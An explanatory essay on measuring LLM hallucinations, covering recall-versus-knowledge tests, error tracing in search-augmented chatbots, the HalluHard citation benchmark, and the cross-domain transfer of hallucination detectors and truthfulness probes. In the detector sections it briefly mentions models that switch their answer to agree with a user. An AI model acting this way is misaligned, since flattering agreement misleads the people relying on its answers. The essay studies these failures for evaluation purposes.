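An experimenter who trains a small model on biographies of invented people knows exactly which facts were in the training text, and so can measure how often a criterion is wrong. Suppose the experimenter writes 1,000 biographies, each with a birthplace, and trains the model on a random 500. The encoding test then marks as encoded 400 of the 500 birthplaces the model saw in training and 50 of the 500 it never saw. The model can therefore guess about 10% of birthplaces from the rest of the biography, so by the formula above it has encoded about 78% of the birthplaces it saw, not 80%.

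The other 22% remain ambiguous even here. The model may have lost these facts as training went on, as Chang and colleagues' models lost much of what they learned from a single exposure, or it may have kept them in a form that the test doesn't bring out. Stating some biographies once and others in many phrasings would help. *Facts in Stats* reports that models recall the first kind poorly, so a criterion that misses stored facts should miss more of them. A small model trained on tidy invented text may still behave differently from a commercial one, so the error rates can't be applied directly to commercial models.

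### Sorting 100 errors

An evaluator with 100 wrong closed-book answers can sort them as follows:

1. **Remove the answers that were right.** Read each response by hand, and repeat the question with a few examples of the expected format. In Sok and colleagues' check on multilingual questions, 4 of the 48 unaided answers that their grader had rejected were correct.
2. **Ask again without a hint.** Use several wordings and at least eight attempts each, with and without thinking, and record how many attempts succeed.
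3. **Ask again with a hint.** Supply the first token of the answer, or the original passage up to the answer, and switch thinking off.
4. **Measure guessing.** Repeat steps 2 and 3 on questions with the same types of answer about events after the training cut-off.
5. **Classify what is left.** An error that the model corrects more reliably than guessing would allow is probably a recall failure. One that it never corrects is probably missing knowledge.

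The result depends heavily on which test is used to decide step 5. Sok and colleagues report how much cueing and repeated sampling overlap for two Llama 3.1 models, so we can calculate how many of every 100 errors would count as recall failures under four rules, before any correction for guessing.

| An error counts as a recall failure if | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| the first token and repeated sampling both correct it | 36 | 29 |
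| the first token corrects it | 46 | 47 |
| at least one of 16 reasoned answers is correct | 59 | 47 |
| either method corrects it | 70 | 65 |

Of the same 100 errors by the smaller model, 36 count as recall failures under the strictest rule and 70 under the loosest. The choice of rule can also change a comparison between models. The smaller model has 12 more recall failures per hundred errors than the larger one when repeated sampling is used to identify them, but the two models have about the same rate when cueing is used.

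Correcting for guessing lowers most of these figures. If step 4 showed that 16 attempts produce a lucky correct answer for 20% of facts the model can't have learned, the 59 would fall to (59 − 20)/0.8, or about 49. The familiar and shifted splits need separate corrections because the answers in one may be easier to guess. Without this correction, a split with guessable answers would seem to have more recall failures and less missing knowledge than it does.

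Neither method recovers the correct answer for about 30 of the smaller model's 100 errors. Some of these answers may be like the ones in Gekhman and colleagues' study that the models ranked first but never produced, so "not recovered" is a more accurate label than "missing knowledge." The evaluator should report the number with a list of the methods tried.

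## Locating the error in systems that search

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web search where a minor Korean folk singer was born, and it names the wrong town. The model may have answered from memory without searching. It may have searched for a misspelling of her name, or the search engine may have no page about her. It may have found the right page and misread it, or found a page that gives the wrong town. A better search engine and more careful reading would each fix only some of these errors.

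Correct answers need checking too. If the model already knew the town, it could answer correctly even when its search found nothing useful, and an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would wrongly credit the search.

### Asking under four conditions

To separate these cases, an evaluator can put every question to the same model under four conditions:

1. Closed-book, to measure what the model can answer from memory.
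2. With the system's own search, as a user would have it. The evaluator saves the queries and the text of every fetched page, because web pages change.
3. With search off and a document in the prompt that a person has confirmed contains the answer. If the model still fails, better search wouldn't have helped.
4. With search off and irrelevant documents of similar length in the prompt. This tests whether useless text draws the model away from a right answer or makes it less willing to decline.

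The instructions about declining to answer have to be the same in all four. The table continues the example of 1,000 questions from the shifted split, and all its numbers are invented.

| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 300 | 280 | 420 | 40% |
| Own search | 700 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Known document | 930 | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Irrelevant documents | 290 | 430 | 280 | 61% |

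Search more than doubles the number of correct answers and cuts the number of false ones. The hallucination rate still rises, because the model now declines only a third of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. When given irrelevant documents, the model gives almost the same number of correct answers, but it declines 140 fewer questions and gives 150 more false answers. When its search finds nothing useful, this system would probably be less truthful than the same model without search.

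### Judging whether the fetched text is enough

The evaluator also needs to know whether the pages the system retrieved contained an answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) gives a language model the question and the retrieved documents, and asks whether the answer can be inferred from them. Checking for the right words wouldn't be enough, since a page can mention Florence without saying that Dante was born there. A separate grader sorts the system's responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations, counting both empty responses and "I don't know" as abstentions.

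The prompt for the sufficiency check doesn't include the correct answer. A page that gives the wrong birthplace would therefore count as sufficient, and the evaluator has to compare the page with the answer key to find false sources. The printed prompt for one of the judges, FLAME, also swaps its two definitions, so "sufficient" means the documents are not sufficient. This may only be a slip in the paper, but anyone who reuses the prompt will need to correct it.

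The paper relies on earlier evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro grades free-form answers much as people do. That model is from 2024, so an evaluator today would use a newer judge and check a sample of its verdicts by hand. The method itself doesn't depend on any particular model. Applied to the 1,000 invented responses with search, it might give these results:

| Fetched text | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Total |
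|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to answer | 560 | 90 | 10 | 660 |
| Not enough | 140 | 110 | 90 | 340 |

The system answered 70% of the questions correctly, but its search found enough text for only 66%. Suppose the model also answered 120 of the 140 questions in the lower left cell correctly when tested closed-book. Those answers probably came from memory and hid failed searches. The other 20 may be guesses or inferences, or the judge may have overlooked a useful passage.

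In 200 cases, the retrieved text wasn't enough and the model's memory didn't help, and the model declined to answer 90 of them. Better search would make these cases rarer, and training the model to decline would help with the rest.

### Tracing 200 wrong answers

The evaluator can use the saved pages and the results from the other three conditions to find the cause of most of the 200 wrong answers. The model also got 24 of these questions wrong when the known document was in the prompt, regardless of what the search had fetched. For the other 176, the evaluator reads the fetched pages. If none of them contains an answer, a person tries better queries on the same search engine.

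| What the evaluator finds | Errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model also fails with the known document | 24 | Undecided: misreading, a faulty question or grading |
| Fetched pages give only the wrong answer | 18 | False or outdated source |
| Fetched pages give both answers | 12 | Undecided: false source or poor choice between sources |
| Fetched pages give only the right answer | 46 | Document ignored or misread |
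| No fetched page has an answer, but a better query finds one | 42 | Poor query |
| No fetched page has an answer, and no query finds one | 33 | Missing document, or one that the engine ranks too low |
| The system did not search | 25 | Decision to answer from memory |

In the 46 cases where the system had found the answer, the model could read the known document correctly on its own. It may have lost the answer among the other pages, or used what it remembered instead. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, report that models frequently add unsupported or contradictory statements even with relevant text in the prompt. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and giving them to a model along with the question.)

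The 33 cases in which no query worked are less certain than the 42 in which one did, because the person searching may not have thought of the right words. If the evaluator knows the address of a page with the answer, searching for the page's exact title can show whether the engine has indexed it. When the system didn't search, the evaluator can use the closed-book methods to test whether the model lacked the fact or failed to recall it. Saved pages also show whether an outdated answer, like those Full Fact found, came from an old page or from the model's memory.

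Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the model got 200 of 1,000 questions wrong with search, but had answered 30 of those 200 correctly closed-book. Some of these answers would have changed even without search. If two closed-book runs disagreed on whether 40 of the 1,000 answers were right, about 20 would have changed from right to wrong by chance, so only about 10 of the 30 losses would need another explanation. Running each condition several times gives an estimate of how many answers change by chance.

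### How HalluHard checks citations

On some tests, search leaves few errors. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates from 0.6% to 5.7% for five models on three tests of factual writing. The companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, shows rates from 0.8% to 37.7% for seven models. Two of the seven are missing from the chart with browsing, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable.

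Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) say in *HalluHard* that such tests often ask about topics that many websites cover. They built a benchmark meant to stay difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000.

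After each of the model's first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. In the three fields other than programming, the prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim. Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of these three fields and checked up to five claims per response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per field.

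The automatic judge searches the web for each cited source and can open the full text, including PDF files. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support it. The reported rate is the share of all checked claims that fail, whereas the hallucination rate used so far leaves supported claims out of the denominator. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and one is enough to fail the whole response.

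These rules measure whether citations support claims, not whether the claims are true. The judge once rejected a reference because the article ended on page 645 and the citation listed 644. It also fails a claim if the source supports only part of it. A false claim can pass if its source contains the same error. On more than 120 claims about research papers, the judge agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

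The table gives the rates for the two models that appear both with and without search. GPT-5.2 was in its thinking mode.

| | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
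| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned.

### Real sources, unsupported claims

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Search cut this from 28.1% of claims to 6.4% for GPT-5.2, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Subtracting these figures from the overall rates gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. With search, this share fell from 45% to 23% for Claude but hardly changed for GPT-5.2, going from 47% to 46%.

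GPT-5.2 improved somewhat, because search gave it many more correct references. Among claims with a correct reference, the share that the source didn't support fell from 66% to 49%. Still, a reader who checked only that the cited papers existed would have missed most of the remaining errors.

Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have cited papers after reading only an abstract or a search snippet. Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between the two models. If so, Claude's lower rate doesn't show that it reads more carefully.

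HalluHard can't show whether a model misread a paper or never opened it, because the claim fails in the same way in both cases. An evaluator could put the full text of the cited paper in the prompt and ask again. If most of GPT-5.2's unsupported claims disappeared, the main problem would be access to the documents.

Some errors also carry over from earlier in the conversation. In research conversations without search or thinking, GPT-5.2 gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them later. Six other model configurations repeated between 4% and 12.5% of theirs. The four-condition test therefore works best on opening questions, where there are no earlier answers to affect the result.

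### Did search make some models worse?

Search lowered both averages, but two of the eight rates went up. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose by 2.1 points and Claude's on programming by 3.3. These two increases are the only support for the claim that search makes some models worse, and both could be due to chance.

GPT-5.2's legal figure without search is based on 1,472 claims. If the figure with search is based on about as many, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 3.4 points. For Claude's programming answers, with 600 responses in each condition, it is about 5 points. Claims from the same conversation aren't independent, which widens these margins, though using the same opening questions in both conditions may narrow them. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases varied from 25.7% to 33.5% depending on how much reasoning effort Fan and colleagues allowed, and that 7.8-point range is much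 larger than the 2.1 points.

Even a real increase might come from the model attempting more rather than being wrong more often about the same things. This especially affects programming answers, because a single invented function makes the whole response count as a failure. If each function call has a 1% chance of being invented, a response with 30 calls fails 26% of the time, and one with 35 calls fails 30% of the time. Claude's increase could therefore come from slightly longer programs.

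The opposite can happen in the other three fields, where a falling rate can hide a rise in the number of false claims. Suppose a response without search makes 10 cited claims and 6 of them fail. With search it makes 25, and 30% of them fail. The rate has halved, but the user now reads 7 or 8 unsupported claims instead of 6. Because the judge checks at most five claims per response, the published rates can't show such a change.

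The results for reasoning effort show that the number of claims a model makes and its error rate can change independently. On legal cases without search, raising Claude Opus 4.5's effort from low to high increased the number of claims in the sample from 1,184 to 1,454, but its error rate only fell from 46.2% to 44.8%, so failed claims rose from about 547 to 651. GPT-5.2 also made more claims at high effort than with reasoning off, but its failed claims fell from about 588 to 380.

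The main results don't include claim counts with search, so they can't show whether search led either model to make more claims. An evaluator could find out by counting every claim and reporting the average number of supported and unsupported claims per response, along with the rate.

### Why search is weaker on rare facts

Search is often least reliable on facts the language model doesn't know, which is where users need it most. Many systems use dense retrieval, in which a second model turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, and the system returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This retrieval model also learned from text, so it can have the same weakness on rare names as the language model.

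Zhang and colleagues used PopQA to test several methods of searching Wikipedia. The table shows how often at least one of the top ten passages contained the answer. Contriever and NV-Embed use dense retrieval, while BM25 is an older method that matches words. RPDR is the method they propose.

| Search method | Rare entities | Infrequent | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
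| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

NV-Embed found the answer for nine in ten questions about frequent entities but for little more than half of those about rare ones. BM25 did better on rare entities than on frequent ones, possibly because an unusual name matches few pages, while a famous one appears in many passages that don't contain the answer. On EntityQuestions, a similar test, BM25 instead did worse on rare entities (48.3%) than on frequent ones (55.0%), and NV-Embed scored about the same on the rare ones (48.4%).

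Further training can reduce this weakness. Zhang and colleagues generated questions about less popular entities and used them to train Contriever further, which raised its result on PopQA's rare entities by 22 points. The new version, RPDR, was good at telling apart simple but similar names, such as Pope John X and Pope John XIX, but still struggled with names that have unusual spellings. Choosing between RPDR and BM25 for each question improved the results again.

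A rough calculation shows how weak search and weak memory add up. Let $R$ be the chance that search finds a document with the answer, $d$ the model's accuracy when it does, and $m$ its accuracy from memory when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{accuracy with search} = R\,d + (1-R)\,m$$

In NV-Embed's results, $R$ is about 55% for rare entities and 90% for frequent ones. If $d$ is 95% for both, and $m$ is 20% for rare entities and 80% for frequent ones, accuracy with search is about 61% on rare entities and 93.5% on frequent ones. If search found rare entities as often as frequent ones, accuracy on rare entities would be 87.5%, so weaker search would account for about 26 points of the 32-point gap.

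These retrieval figures may be too high, because a passage can contain the right word without supporting the answer. The test also covers only Wikipedia, so it doesn't show how well commercial search engines do on the whole web. Those engines have far more pages, but there may be only one useful page about a local driving school or an obscure podcast, and no other source to contradict it if it's wrong.

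The model also has to decide to search. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about real artworks by lesser-known artists and real papers with fewer than 50 citations, then asked the same kinds of question about invented artworks and papers. Models declined more often on the invented ones and tended to give false answers about the obscure real ones, perhaps because a few traces in the training text encouraged a guess. A model willing to guess may also skip the search. An evaluator can check this by comparing how often the system searches on the familiar and shifted splits.

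A failed search for a rare name often returns a page about something better known with a similar name, so random irrelevant documents are a poor substitute for real search results. For a question about Stuart Woods's novel *Choke*, the evaluator could instead put pages about Chuck Palahniuk's *Choke* in the prompt. If the model ignores random documents but names Palahniuk after reading these pages, it needs to get better at telling similar names apart, and a general instruction to ignore irrelevant text may not help.

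## Testing whether detectors and truthfulness training carry over

A hallucination detector is a program that scores how likely each of a model's answers is to be false, so that an application can warn the user or run a search. Developers can also train the model itself to answer more accurately or to decline when it is unsure. They develop both methods on particular questions, and either method can work well on those questions but fail on others. For example, a detector built on trivia might catch most false answers about films but few about case law.

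### Reading a transfer table

The standard test is to train a detector on questions from one field, run it on every field, and repeat this for each field. The results form a table with a row for each training field and a column for each test field. The diagonal shows how well each detector does on new questions from its own field, and the other cells show how well it transfers to other fields.

Each cell usually contains an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. As the AUROC falls toward 0.5, the level of random guessing, the detector gets worse at telling false answers from correct ones. Well below 0.5, it tends to score correct answers higher than false ones.

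AUROC doesn't depend on what share of the answers are false, so it suits comparisons between a familiar split and a shifted one. In the earlier scoring example, 11% of attempted answers were false on the familiar split and 48% on the shifted one. A detector that flags 80% of false answers and 40% of correct ones on both splits is equally good on both, but about 20% of the answers it flags would be false on the familiar split and 65% on the shifted one.

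Pooling the splits can make a useless detector look good. Suppose a detector gives every answer about an obscure subject a high score and every other answer a low one. It can't tell false answers from correct ones within either split, so its AUROC is 0.5 on each. Its AUROC on the pooled answers from the same example would be 0.73, because false answers are more common on the shifted split. Evaluators therefore need to calculate AUROC separately for common and rare facts.

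### Hallucination neurons in six fields

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, ran the cross-field test on detectors built from a model's neurons. These are small units inside the model, several hundred thousand of them in a model of this size, each of which computes one number, its activation. Gao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of neurons were enough to predict hallucinations on general trivia. Vaddi and Vaddi applied the method to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

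1. They asked each model 1,000 questions per field and marked the answers right or wrong.
2. For each question, they recorded every neuron's activation and multiplied it by the size of the neuron's outgoing weights, to estimate how much the neuron contributed.
3. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted wrong answers from these numbers, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that kept a weight were the "hallucination neurons" for that field.
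4. They tested each classifier on all six fields.

The table gives the average AUROC across the five models.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
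| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The average was 0.783 within a field and 0.563 across fields. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature and that developers have to calibrate this kind of detector for each field.

The fall of 0.220 removed 78% of the detectors' power, because they had scored only 0.283 above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The paper's figure of about 28% understates the loss because it treats 0 as the score of a detector with no power. If the scores of correct and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at 0.783 has to flag about 40% of correct answers to catch 80% of the false ones. A detector at 0.563 has to flag 73%, and one that guessed would flag 80%.

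All five models showed a gap, from 0.16 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.29 for Phi-3.5-mini. Even the within-field detectors were weak on the code questions, but those questions don't explain the gap, since the average is slightly larger without them, at 0.23.

The meaning of the gap is less clear because the six fields also involve different tasks. The financial task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, the moral task is to judge behaviour, and the code task is to decide whether a program has a security flaw. Vaddi and Vaddi count any wrong answer as a hallucination, although misjudging sentiment is different from inventing a fact. The legal and science detectors transferred best to each other. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to a shared need for structured reasoning, but both tests are also multiple-choice, so the detectors may have picked up something about the format.

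Some individual detectors reversed. For Nemotron-4B, the detector trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which Vaddi and Vaddi take as a sign that the same neurons predict errors in one field and correct answers in the other. A simpler explanation is possible when a task has only two answers. A detector that has learned to recognise "yes" will reverse if the model's errors are mostly "yes" on one task and mostly "no" on another. The other four models averaged about 0.58 on the same pair of fields, so detectors don't generally reverse between code and morality.

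Some of the test samples are also small. The smallest has 26 questions, and even if half the answers were false, the 95% margin of error on an AUROC near 0.5 would be about 0.23. The averages in the table are more reliable than any single model's result.

### Transfer between sets of factual questions

Transfer looks better when all the questions ask for facts. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the neuron method on Gemma 3 (4B) with general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). The average AUROC was 0.83 within a question set and 0.73 across sets, about half the drop that Vaddi and Vaddi found. The detector trained on trivia did better on the biomedical questions (0.868) than on trivia (0.811).

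Cavus and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or in none, which removes the cases hardest to classify. They also counted refusals as incorrect answers, so a detector could gain points by recognising a refusal.

A detector can keep some of its ability to rank answers and still be useless with its old cut-off. The biomedical detector scored 0.626 on trivia and 0.646 on NQ-Open, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on false answers and on correct ones) was 50% on both, no better than guessing. Someone who moves a detector to a new field therefore needs some labelled answers from that field, even if only to reset the cut-off.

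The biomedical and NQ-Open detectors had no neurons in common, yet each worked to some extent on the other's questions. Many neurons have similar activations, and the regression penalty keeps only a few of them, more or less arbitrarily. So two fields may share a signal even if their lists of hallucination neurons differ.

Before the work on neurons, research on probes had found that detectors transfer poorly. Probes are classifiers trained on a model's internal calculations, like the one Gekhman and colleagues trained. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an early probe told true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, but that such probes have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of data.

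Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most of the cross-dataset scores for Mistral-7B were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal of truthfulness, because the scoring counted a reversed ranking as a success and so no score could fall below 0.5. On new datasets, the probes rarely did better than a baseline that uses only the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. They did transfer somewhat between TriviaQA and two other datasets that test recall of facts.

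In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), probes likewise transferred between TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but not to or from mathematics or biology. The biology result conflicts with Cavus and colleagues' high score on BioASQ, perhaps because of their filter.

So probes carry over between some sets of short factual questions. None of these studies reports results separately for common and rare facts, and a probe could do well on trivia partly by detecting obscure names.

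### SpikeScore

*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes SpikeScore, a detector that tracks how a model behaves under repeated questioning. It is based on the idea that a model is more likely to reverse itself suddenly if its first answer was false.

After the model's first answer, a program asks follow-up questions until the dialogue has 20 turns. An existing probe called SAPLMA scores each turn for how likely it is to be false. If $S_k$ is the score at turn $k$, then

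$$\text{SpikeScore} = \max_k \left| S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1} \right|$$

Scores that rise steadily from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 give 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0. A jump from 0.3 to 0.9 and back to 0.3 gives 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.2, so the SpikeScore is at least 1.2. The method flags the first answer if the SpikeScore reaches a chosen cut-off. A slow drift in the scores has little effect on the SpikeScore, which helps when a probe generally gives higher scores in one field than in another.

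Deng and colleagues trained on each of six datasets in turn and tested on the other five. The baselines included six methods that need no training (such as measuring how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer), three ordinary detectors, and two detectors that other researchers designed to transfer, PRISM and ICR Probe. The table gives average cross-dataset AUROCs for five of the methods. InterrogateLLM is one of the better methods that need no training.

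| | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Qwen 3 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA alone | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.650 | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.683 |
| PRISM | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.707 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

The same probe scored about 0.57 on a single answer and 0.75 to 0.79 when Deng and colleagues looked for spikes across the dialogue. SpikeScore's lead over ICR Probe is less consistent. On the smallest Llama model the two are nearly tied, and ICR Probe did better with three of the six training sets. SpikeScore also needs 19 extra responses for each answer it checks.

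SpikeScore might work less well on a model that avoids contradicting itself or the user. Deng and colleagues instructed the models never to contradict the user or point out an error, and the AUROC changed by less than 0.02, though the models often stopped following the instruction after four or five turns. SpikeScore also did well on answers written with retrieved documents, scoring 0.76 to 0.87 after training on ordinary conversations about a passage.

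Deng and colleagues also derive a lower bound of 77.5% on how often a false answer gets a higher SpikeScore than a correct one. The bound depends on averages and spreads that they measured on the test datasets, so it isn't guaranteed to hold in a new field.

The main limitation for unfamiliar facts is the choice of datasets. Two consist of mathematics problems, two give the model a passage containing the answer, and one tests common sense. Only TriviaQA asks the model to recall facts about the world without help. The results are good evidence that SpikeScore transfers between tasks, but they don't show whether it would work as well on obscure facts, such as a minor painter's birthplace, as on well-known ones.

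### Making the model itself more truthful

To test whether truthfulness training carries over, an evaluator runs the model before and after training on questions held out from the training set and on questions from a different set. Suppose a developer trains a model on trivia to decline when it is unsure, then tests it on 1,000 legal questions. The rows of this invented table show what the model did before training, and the columns show what it did afterwards.

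| | Correct after | Wrong after | Declined after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 230 | 10 | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 240 | 250 | 500 |
| Declined before | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Total after | 240 | 250 | 510 | 1,000 |

False answers fell by half, from 500 to 250, and nearly all of the improvement came from declining. Only 10 wrong answers became correct. The training made the model decline selectively, since it now declines 50% of the questions it used to get wrong and 20% of those it used to get right. If it had simply become more reluctant to answer, the two percentages would be about the same. If they were 60% and 5% on the trivia questions, the model's caution would have carried over to law, but it would be worse at telling which answers to withhold there than on trivia. Before concluding that training has failed to transfer, the evaluator should check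 the format of the answers, because format explained most of the apparent loss after Chen and colleagues' medical training.

Some studies train a model to judge its own answers, which it would need to do to choose which questions to decline. Azizian and colleagues describe two in their review of earlier work. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on a varied mixture of tasks and found that its judgements were worse on tasks outside the training data but still generalised fairly well. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported good results on a couple of unseen datasets but didn't test transfer systematically. Better judgements reduce false statements only if the model acts on them.

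Instead of training a model, researchers can alter its activations while it answers, which takes less compute. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activation that separate true statements from false ones, and added them to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested this on SimpleQA Verified, which they hadn't used to find the patterns. For each question, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

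Patterns specific to one kind of truth increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. A pattern that worked for every kind of truth reduced the difference by 0.07. The effects were smallest where the wrong answer was already more probable, so this method would probably correct few errors. Since the test compares only two supplied answers, it can't show whether the model would make fewer false statements or decline to answer more often.

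Altering hallucination neurons has done no better. Vaddi and Vaddi switched them off in three models, and the share of wrong answers changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which chance could explain. When Cavus and colleagues did the same in Gemma, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. A neuron can help predict errors without causing them.

### No common signal, or a shortcut?

Detectors may transfer poorly because models have no common internal signal of truthfulness. Or models may have one that the detectors missed because the training questions offered an easier cue.

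Azizian and colleagues provide the best evidence that different tasks share no common signal of correctness. They trained probes on a mixture of six tasks and tested them on a seventh, and performance still dropped substantially, which suggests that probes don't fail only because of quirks in a single training set. No weighted combination of six separate probes, one for each training task, matched a probe trained on the seventh task. The model's activations differed far more between tasks than between right and wrong answers, so a probe may need different directions for different tasks.

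There is also plenty of evidence that detectors rely on shortcuts. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, built a detector that only compares text, without looking inside the model, and it scored almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks. They tested 22 methods on 12 models and found that most of the established ones were near chance once they controlled for benchmark flaws of this kind. SAPLMA was one of the exceptions, so its poor transfer in Deng and colleagues' tests is probably not due to text cues alone. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also suggests that evaluation flaws may have inflated results on RAGTruth, a common test set, and finds that every method it considered did no better than random on new data.

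*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives the clearest case of a signal that was present but missed. A model processes text in a series of layers, and a probe can read any of them. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. But when the statements contained "not", the probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, labeling nearly every true statement false and nearly every false one true. Probes trained on the same simple statements but reading the middle layers classified the negated statements well. An evaluator who tested only an early layer would have wrongly concluded that the model represents the truth of negated statements separately.

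The link between a statement's wording and its truth can reverse in the same way. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the wording of statements about cities, then tested it on negated versions, where it scored 0.35 (chance is 0.5). Within most of the study's truth datasets, though, a classifier using only wording scored close to chance, so wording can't explain why probes do well on them.

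Ying and colleagues argue that both general and specific signals exist. In Llama 3.3 (70B), probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical or fictional, worked well on the others but failed (AUROC about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* treats the low similarity between probe directions as evidence that the signals are separate, but Ying and colleagues found that an ordinary measure of similarity predicts transfer only moderately well. A measure that gives more weight to the directions in which activations vary most explained 98% of the variation in transfer.

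This is good evidence that failed transfer between two sets doesn't rule out a common signal. It is weaker evidence that the signal would extend to a new field, because the combined probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on. Azizian and colleagues' probes also came close to the specialised ones when the training data included the target task. The two studies' results are therefore largely consistent, and the important test is whether a probe works on a field left out of its training data.

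*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) ran such tests with a much more varied training set and reports that its probes generalise across tasks. According to Ying and colleagues, it used more than 40 datasets, so six tasks may have been too few. But *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) points out that the 2024 study tested its probes only on true and false statements written for the test, which may not resemble a model's own hallucinations.

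The shortcut explanation seems more likely for many of the cases where a detector fails to carry over from one dataset to another, but a developer who needs a detector for a new field still can't count on finding the common signal without examples from that field. Detectors are also limited by what the model has learned. If a model never learned where a painter was born, its activations can't show that "Lyon" is wrong, though they may show that the model is guessing. A detector trained on facts the model knows might learn to recognise falsehood and miss these guesses. Evaluators could test this by training a detector on PopQA's most popular subjects and testing it on the least popular ones, using the same question templates for both.
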